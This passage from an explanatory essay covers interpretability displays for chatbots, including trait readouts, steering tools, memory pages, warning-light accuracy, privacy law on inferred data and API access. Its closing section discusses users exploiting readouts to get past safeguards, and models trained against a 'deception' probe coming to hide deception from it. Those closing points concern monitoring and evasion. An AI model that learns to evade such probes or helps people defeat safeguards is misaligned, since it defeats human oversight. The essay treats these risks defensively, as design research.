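It is less clear whether the scores should have this role. One participant asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and called it "very kind and empathetic". The empathy score was negative on every turn, and the researchers count this as one of the participant's errors. They also say that the replies read as supportive, so the score may have been wrong instead. In another conversation, the live scores matched the participant's impression. This participant, who had the static display, found the assistant "incredibly robotic and uncaring" although the sunburst indicated mild empathy. The live scores, which the participant couldn't see, had turned strongly negative after a question about retirement savings.

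Independent readers who rated the replies without seeing any scores could settle such cases. The researchers did check that messages meant to bring out a trait moved its score in the right direction. With the assistant, messages meant to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, but those meant to bring out sycophancy, one of the traits a user would most want a warning about, raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06.

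All three displays use small open models from 2023 and 2024, because the designer needs access to the activations and the readings have to appear quickly. The vectors and probes don't transfer to other models. People would probably be just as willing to look at a similar panel on a current commercial chatbot, but the studies can't show how accurate it would be.

### Public tools for looking inside a model

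Displays for ordinary users are still rare. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, describe eleven interfaces that expose a network's internal representations, and only three are for ordinary users. Evidence about users is also rare. *From Attribution to Action* (2026), which studies a tool for steering models, names only two works on steering that measured outcomes for users. One of them tested ConceptViz, a feature browser, with 12 people.

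The tool that came closest to an ordinary chatbot was a free chat interface by Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability. As Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains, the company trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of Llama-3-8B at layer 19, using real chatbot conversations. Claude labelled each feature by looking for what the texts that activated it, strongly or weakly, had in common. When the chatbot answered, the interface listed the features that seemed to have contributed most, and the user could turn each one up or down. If h_i is how active a feature is and w_i is its direction, changing it to a new value h̃_i gives

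x̃ = x + (h̃_i − h_i) w_i,

so everything else in the activation vector x stays the same.

The company's own observations show that such controls are hard to interpret. Some features reliably changed the answers, while others with nearly the same label had little or no effect. Many features had near-duplicates. Turning up one was usually enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing it often required turning down several, so a user who turned down "formal tone" and saw no difference couldn't conclude that the feature was irrelevant. Some of the most influential features were active on punctuation or special tokens, and their labels were the least reliable because Claude described the token and missed what the feature recorded about the context.

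Goodfire withdrew the interface in February 2026. The company's current product, Silico, is a workspace for people who train and debug models, and users have to request access.

Transluce took a similar approach with individual neurons. Its observability interface attaches a written description to each neuron, so users can search for a concept, see which neurons contributed to an answer and change a group of them at once. The Slashdot summary of Zittrain's article credits this tool with helping to reveal Llama's assumptions about its user.

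Neuronpedia, an open platform founded by the engineer Johnny Lin, now brings many such tools together. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and vectors, steer a model with them, or trace how features led to an answer. The site covers dozens of open models, including Qwen3.6-27B and Llama 3.3 70B. It also hosts demonstrations of the Jacobian lens, natural language autoencoders and the Assistant Axis. The Assistant Axis demonstration shows a conversation with and without activation capping. The site also lists Drift Calibrator, an MIT Media Lab project, under research on user interfaces.

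These tools can show far more than TalkTuner's four traits, but the user has to know what to look for. A user checking whether a chatbot represents them as a beginner would have to find the relevant features among thousands, judge whether their labels are right, and steer the features to see whether they affect the chatbot's answers.

*DimSteer* (2026), an interface for writers, avoids the search by finding controls for each prompt. It has the model write several versions of a text, records the activations and finds the directions in which they differ most. These directions become the controls, which might correspond to something like tone or level of detail, but nobody chooses them in advance. *DimSteer* calls each control an "interface hypothesis". It applies only to that prompt, and the writer has to try it to work out what it does. It is sensible to treat the labels on any of these tools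 as hypotheses too.

### Memory pages in commercial chatbots

Most people will have seen the information a chatbot has stored about them displayed on a memory page. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT has had two kinds of memory since April 2025: saved memories, which users have asked it to keep, and insights it gathers from past conversations. Memory can also draw on a user's custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail.

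According to a guide by AI Toolbox, checked against OpenAI's help pages in September 2026, users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, correct it, mark a subject with "Don't mention this again", and see the sources behind a personalised reply. Not every account has all of these options. The summary may also leave out some of what memory can draw on, so users can't rely on it to find everything they might object to.

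OpenAI warns that deleting a ChatGPT conversation doesn't delete memories saved from it, and that turning off saved memories doesn't erase them. Turning off memory doesn't delete past conversations either, and OpenAI says ChatGPT may learn from them again if the user turns memory back on.

Some users prefer a list of saved memories to a summary. In a thread on the company's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one person describes using the list to configure ChatGPT and finds the change to a summary disruptive. Users can decide exactly what the chatbot keeps in a list, but they have to trust that a summary is complete and accurately worded.

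A memory page, unlike a readout, lists text that the product may put into the model's input. It doesn't rely on a probe, which could misread an activation, and removing an entry keeps it out of later inputs if no other copy remains. But the page doesn't show what the model infers from the text. "Has a daughter starting school" could lead a model to assume that the user is a woman in her thirties, and the page would look the same whether or not it did. TalkTuner could show that assumption, but not the memory behind it. A memory page also wouldn't have revealed the effect that Zhong and colleagues measured, in which a recognised name lowered Claude's stated confidence by a few points.

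### Showing people what a model could infer

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) tests the Reflective Layer, a tool built for the study. It takes a person's exported ChatGPT history and uses a language model to extract facts from the messages, then draw conclusions that the person never stated. For example, it might conclude from a request for help with a sick-leave email that the user feels pressure to work while ill. Each conclusion comes with a confidence level and links to the messages that led to it.

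This separate process draws its conclusions without reading ChatGPT's activations, so they show only what a model could infer, which may differ from what ChatGPT did infer. The study is therefore about how people react to such a display, however it is produced.

Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 conclusions the system had drawn about them. The users had picked about half of these because they stood out, and the system had added the ones it rated most sensitive. The users considered 77% of the conclusions accurate. This is a lenient test, because people readily accept general statements about their character, but the users were quick to spot certain mistakes. One person had pasted in a job advert, and the system treated a detail from it as a fact about that person. It also treated another person's one-off request as a habit.

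People were generally more curious than upset. Average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. Surprise mattered as much as content. Conclusions that people found both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort of 1.7, compared with 3.2 for those that were intrusive but expected. One participant accepted the conclusion that she was socially isolated, but hadn't realised that her conversations could reveal it. People saw no good reason for the system to know 23 of the 166 conclusions they considered accurate.

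Comfort also depended on who would use the information. It averaged 3.75 for the chatbot's own provider, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that act on the user's behalf. The participants had volunteered to share their chat histories with a research tool, so people in general may be less comfortable.

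## Choosing what to show, to whom and in what form

TalkTuner shows four traits, the MIT sunbursts show six or eight pairs, and Neuronpedia offers tens of millions of features. A designer has to decide which few to show an ordinary user. Viégas and Wattenberg expected this to be the most important design decision and thought only extensive experimentation could settle it, though their 2023 essay suggests where to start.

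### Gauges, warning lights and faces

The essay includes a mock-up of a chat with a panel on the left, where the user can choose which parts of the user model and system model to see. The panel would stay visible throughout the conversation. An orange highlight marks a rapid change, in this case from a factual answer to a more fictional one. By contrast, Google's "Why This Ad" feature has long given people a rough account of why they see an advert, but only on request.

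Viégas and Wattenberg wanted instruments as plain as a fuel gauge or the light on a coffeemaker. Such instruments are enough if the important readings are simple numbers or yes-or-no values. A dial can also show abstract information that has no matching facial expression, such as whether the text is fiction. And it reminds people that they are using a machine, which is easy to forget when it writes "I".

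They advise against cartoon faces because a drawing implies more than the data justify. A frown for a high "hostile" reading would suggest that the chatbot feels hostile, but the same direction also responds to hostile characters in stories. Drawing the user is worse because, even if the only reading is "adult", the cartoon needs hair, skin and clothes, which the user will reasonably take as part of the guess.

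Words can mislead in the same way, and the essay takes no firm position on this. In the Slashdot discussion, one reader objected to Zittrain's use of "beliefs" and "judgments" because they suggest a moral agent where there are only statistical correlations. A label such as "This answer assumes you live in France" can avoid much of this problem because it describes the answer without implying a mind, and the user can check it against the text.

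Viégas and Wattenberg argue that a panel is useful even though a chatbot can say anything in words, because people can talk too and we still watch their faces and hands. Later evidence supports them, since recent Claude models hardly ever mention that a recognised name has affected their answers. Weaver reports that participants at a 2025 interpretability workshop at Harvard had a different concern, that interfaces often simplify a complex system in ways that obscure it. Gauges carry this risk, because a dial looks equally authoritative whether or not the number behind it is reliable.

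The essay proposes, among other things, letting users see the instability in the readings. When a Tesla waits at a traffic light, the cars drawn on its screen sometimes jump between lanes, and the driver learns that the software doesn't perceive the road perfectly. A chatbot's panel could likewise flicker between "adult" and "child", and the user could then clear up the confusion. Smoothing the readings to make them look professional would remove this information.

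Highlighting sudden changes saves space because a feature that is usually unimportant can stay hidden until it shifts. But the more features a panel tracks, the more often one will jump by chance. If it tracks 40, and each has an independent 1% chance of a meaningless jump after any message, about a third of messages will trigger a highlight.

The essay also proposes a warning light for when the system judges the user negatively, which might have helped people who talked to Bing in early 2023. So far, nobody has shown that a chatbot stores such a judgment. Researchers can detect harmful requests, but that is different from detecting a negative judgment of the user. A light labeled "the chatbot may have taken this request as harmful" would fit the evidence better, and an innocent user would know what to explain.

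### Deciding whether a feature belongs on the panel

Viégas and Wattenberg suggest borrowing an old rule about speech, that it should be true, necessary and kind. For a readout, "true" has to mean that it reliably matches what the model represents, even if the model is wrong about the user. "Necessary" is worth splitting into whether a feature affects the answers and whether the user can do anything about it, because the first doesn't guarantee the second. "Kind" means that seeing the readout does no harm.

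Inferred gender is a difficult case by nearly every criterion. From a single real conversation, even a powerful model guessed the user's gender correctly only about nine percentage points more often than it would have by always naming the most common one. Steering shows that inferred gender can affect advice on clothes, but topic had more influence than gender on salary recommendations. Users can easily correct a wrong guess, but some will find it hurtful, and a correct guess could reveal something private to anyone else who sees the screen. Viégas and Wattenberg use gender as their example of information that may be useful but still undesirable to show.

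Zittrain argues for showing such guesses anyway. In an example from the *Atlantic* essay, a user asks Llama for a baby-shower gift. When the user mentions the Upper East Side of Manhattan, the gauge moves to upper-class and the model suggests Gucci Baby. When the user adds that they work in a factory in Queens and will take the subway, the gauge moves to working-class and male, and the model suggests a blanket. Zittrain argues that letting "users or their proxies" see this would expose disparities that otherwise go unnoticed. A proxy such as an auditor can compare thousands of answers across genders without showing any individual a guess about their own gender. For the individual, a line such as "these suggestions are for menswear", with a button to change it, provides most of the benefit and needs no probe.

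A programming assistant may estimate a developer's skill accurately, but showing the estimate would reassure some developers and insult others. The evidence that models track expertise is also limited, and it's unclear how much an inferred level affects the replies. A designer could instead offer a slider from "introductory" to "advanced" that describes the explanation rather than the person. Moving the slider could add an instruction to the prompt, which takes less work than steering and is easier to test.

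The second test should read "affects the answers or predicts something important about them", because the likelihood that an answer is wrong only has to predict errors, even if it has no effect on the answer. By that standard, it is the best of the four candidates. Probes give fairly well-calibrated estimates on factual questions, and the user can respond to a warning by checking a source. The harm is false reassurance. A model can be confidently wrong and a probe may reflect that confidence, so it would be a mistake to pair the warning with a green tick for answers that seem likely to be right.

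A light that shows when the chatbot is writing fiction would be harmless and easy to act on. But users who ask for a story already know it is fiction, so the light would be useful only when the chatbot switches to fiction unasked. The Jacobian lens shows "fictional" when Claude plays a character, but also when Claude represents its situation as a possible test, and nobody has measured how often such a light would be right. The light might also stay off when it was most needed, because a model that invents a court case during legal research may not represent the case as fiction.

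### How often a warning is right

Suppose a detector catches 90% of bad replies and also fires on 5% of good ones. That sounds accurate. But if 1 reply in 100 is bad, then 10,000 replies include 100 bad ones, of which it flags 90, and 9,900 good ones, of which it flags 495. Only 90 of the 585 warnings are right, or about 15%. In general,

share of warnings that are right = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b)),

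where b is the share of replies that are bad, s the share of bad replies the detector catches, and f the share of good replies it wrongly flags. The same detector gives very different results as b changes.

| Bad replies | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% |

The last row shows how a test can mislead a designer. Researchers often evaluate detectors on equal numbers of good and bad examples, and this detector looks excellent on such a set. A probe trained on a balanced set will also tend to overstate the probability of error in use, and may show "95% likely to be wrong" on replies of which only 15% are wrong. The AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how common bad replies are.

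If 1 reply in 100 is bad and the detector catches 90% of bad replies, it must flag no more than about 0.9% of good replies for half its warnings to be right. A second check on the flagged replies would also help. If each check caught 90% of bad replies and wrongly flagged 5% of good ones, and the two made their mistakes independently, 77% of the remaining warnings would be right and 81% of bad replies would be caught. Two probes that read the same activations will probably share many mistakes, so the second check should use something else, such as a search for a source.

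In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave people alarms while they worked on another task. Most participants responded to a share of the alarms roughly equal to the share that were true. If chatbot users did the same, they would check about 15% of the warnings and so discover only about 14 of the 100 bad replies, even though the detector flags 90. Laboratory alarms differ from notes beside a chat, but it is hard to doubt that users would also check fewer warnings if most were false.

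Unlike an alarm, a number lets users set their own threshold. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that showing a model's confidence helped people rely on it more when it was likely to be right, but didn't make their final decisions more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the user has some other way to find the right one, so a display should put the means of checking next to the number.

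Wording also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect. This result counts slightly against the idea that plain instruments are best, since the more human phrasing worked better. A designer could test a plain instrument against a chatbot whose wording is driven by a probe.

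A warning that is right 15% of the time is worth showing only if a bad reply would do enough harm. On average, the user has to check 6.5 warnings to find one bad reply, so checking is worthwhile only if missing a bad reply is more than 6.5 times as bad as having to make a check. This is easily true of a wrong drug dose but not of a poor film recommendation. The same detector could therefore use a low threshold for medical questions and show no warnings for most others.

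### When a guess becomes a record

A model's guess about a user's religion may exist only as a pattern in activations that the provider soon discards. A readout turns that pattern into a label with a percentage. If the provider saves the readout, other people can search for it, leak it or demand it.

Explicit records such as chatbot memory readily collect sensitive details. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memories from a group of 80 ChatGPT users, who had obtained their data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Only 4% of the memories followed an explicit request to remember something. About half contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. OpenAI's policy is not to store sensitive information, such as health or religion, unless the user asks, but 7% of the memories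 contained data in the GDPR's most protected categories, most often about health. These shares are rough, because GPT-4o labelled the memories and agreed with human annotators on the legal categories only 74% of the time.

Privacy law covers inferences as well as facts that people provide. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, states in its guidance *How do we ensure lawfulness in AI?* that an inference is personal data if it relates to an identifiable person. In *Tell me something new*, Custers and Vrabec (2024) give the example that 55% of teenagers are gamers, which isn't personal data until someone applies it to John, a teenager. By the same logic, an association between hobbies and gender in a network's weights isn't about anyone in particular, but the label "user: female, 80%" next to an account name is about that account's user.

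Stricter rules apply to "special category" data. The ICO's *What is special category data?* lists race or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used for identification, health, sex life and sexual orientation. None of TalkTuner's four traits is on the list. An inferred trait from the list counts if an organisation intends to infer it or to treat the person differently because of it, however uncertain the guess. A company that stores surnames doesn't need special permission just because some of them suggest an ethnicity, but one that trains a probe for religion and displays the result intends the inference, even if the display shows 55%.

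It is less clear how the rules apply to a chatbot that guesses someone's religion without being asked. The regulator's page on AI uses wider wording, which covers systems that "can" infer such information as well as those meant to. Pinsent Masons (2022) reported that the EU's highest court also took a broad view, ruling that data count as sensitive if someone could deduce a sensitive trait from them, in that case sexual orientation from a spouse's name. On this reading, a chat that mentions a user's husband could be sensitive before anyone builds a display. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* questions how far this reasoning would extend.

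People can often demand to see what a company has inferred about them. California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022) concluded that consumers have a right to know the inferences a business generates internally about them, unless the business can show that an exception applies. In the EU, EDPB's *Right of access* (2025), a summary of guidelines from the union's data protection authorities, says people should receive the actual data, whatever its type or source, normally within a month. Trade secrets may justify removing some details but not refusing the whole request.

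Both rights concern data that a company holds. They would probably cover a stored log of readouts, but they probably would not oblige a provider to decode activations it has already discarded. As Custers and Vrabec read the GDPR, people can have inferred data erased, but they have only a partial right to access it and no right to correct it. TalkTuner's controls would go further, because they let users change an inferred trait. California has since added a right to request corrections, and its definition of personal information includes inferences drawn to create a profile.

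Correcting a readout is more complicated than correcting an ordinary record, because a readout can be wrong about the person while accurately showing what the model assumes about them. The display should read "the chatbot assumes you are French", and a correction should change the model's assumption as well as the displayed label.

The people who might misuse these records include the provider's own business partners. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) describes a chatbot that tailors adverts to each user by default. If the user has memory switched on, the chatbot also uses earlier conversations and saved memories to choose adverts. All five providers the paper compares promise in some form not to sell users' data, but users typically can't tell which contractors may see their conversations. With a log of readouts, an advertiser would not have to interpret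 the chats. Police and courts could also want the log, and California's privacy act expressly leaves businesses free to comply with official inquiries and cooperate with law enforcement.

The EU's rules may soon change. In October 2026, member states agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. However, Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that a new article would clarify when data under a pseudonym count as personal. The same data might be personal for the provider and the contractors that process them for it, but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A separate company that received readouts under random user numbers might then fall outside the GDPR.

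Another provision would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in processing personal data for AI, so they wouldn't need consent. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems warns that this could permit personalised advertising that is now unlawful without consent (The Paypers, *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, 2026). The European Parliament has not yet adopted its position.

The safest design under any of these rules is to compute a reading, show it to the user and discard it. Readings of sensitive traits should stay off unless the user turns them on, and the provider shouldn't compute them in the background. If every reading is discarded, though, nobody can later check whether the readings were less accurate for some groups. Users who volunteer their readings could provide enough data for that check.

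### Access to closed models

Anyone can build a display for Llama, but only the provider can read the activations of a closed model such as Claude or GPT. The API, through which other companies' software uses a model, therefore matters as much as the display. Viégas and Wattenberg note that text is popular partly because it is easy to pass into a website, messaging service or voice system. They propose that providers also return data on the model's internal state, either as a separate stream or as markup within the reply, so that each developer could decide how to present it.

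Nobody outside the company can confirm that the numbers come from the activations, or that the provider hasn't left out embarrassing ones. Participants at the Harvard workshop asked how one can tell an explanation from a performance. Outsiders can test part of this without access to activations. If the API reports that the model assumes the user is French, the model's answers to follow-up questions about currency and capitals should fit that assumption. Outsiders can also change the user's details and see whether the reading and the answers change together. They can't test for features the provider never reports, so an independent reviewer would need deeper access to check which features the provider chose to report.

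An API could also deliver readings to the wrong people. A car dealer whose chatbot received the reading "ready to spend $40,000" would have no reason to show it to the customer. Developers need some readings, such as the likelihood of an error, to build a good product, but traits of the user could go only to a panel that the user controls. This is harder to arrange, but it would keep a tool meant for transparency from being used for sales.

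Different people also need different levels of detail. In *AI Dashboard Design*, a 2024 talk, Viégas argued that research on the insides of networks can make them safer only if lay users can benefit from it as well as experts. Experts can follow up an uncertain reading with further experiments, so it makes sense to show auditors hundreds of readings and users a handful that have passed the tests above.

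The 2025 version of the essay suggests that Viégas and Wattenberg consider adjustable dashboards particularly important for keeping children safe. But a child who can change the reading from "child" to "adult" might switch off the protection that depends on it. For traits that trigger safeguards, users could be allowed to report a mistaken reading but not to change it themselves.

If many products had panels, common standards would become possible. Viégas and Wattenberg point out that speedometers and speed limits work together, since a limit is of little use to a driver who can't see the speed. A regulator could in principle set a limit on some reading of a chatbot's state, but the reading would have to mean the same thing in every model, and current probes and vectors don't transfer even from one model to its successor. A limit on measured error rates would be more practical for now.

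### Readouts as targets

Someone who wants a harmful answer could use a display as feedback, adjusting a request and watching whether the system moves closer to the state they want. Viégas and Wattenberg concede this and compare the display to a speedometer, which may tempt drivers to find out how fast the car can go but still makes driving safer overall. The comparison understates the risk a little, because a display could help users get past a system's safeguards, while a speedometer doesn't help drivers get past a speed limiter. Providers could reduce the risk by showing safety-related readings coarsely or only to auditors. Readings that would help an attacker very little, such as the system's confidence in a historical date, could stay in full view.

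Training can also make the model itself harder to read. Viégas and Wattenberg value a readout partly because it gives people information that the system may not be able to use, but training on the readout can remove this advantage. If developers reward a model for a low "deception" reading, it may become more honest, or it may come to represent deception in a way that the probe misses. The reading would fall in both cases, so people couldn't tell from the display which had happened.

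This can happen without any intention by the model, because training strengthens whatever raises the reward. It can also happen indirectly, for example if users give better ratings to replies shown with reassuring gauges and developers then train on those ratings. Developers can guard against it by keeping some probes out of training and checking them against behaviour after each update. A growing gap between the displayed reading and the readings from these reserved probes would be a reason to distrust the display.

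A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so it can react to its readout only if the reading enters the text. Viégas and Wattenberg suggest a social norm against telling a robot its own emotions. Users would find this norm hard to follow, because they will naturally paste a surprising reading into the chat and ask what it means.
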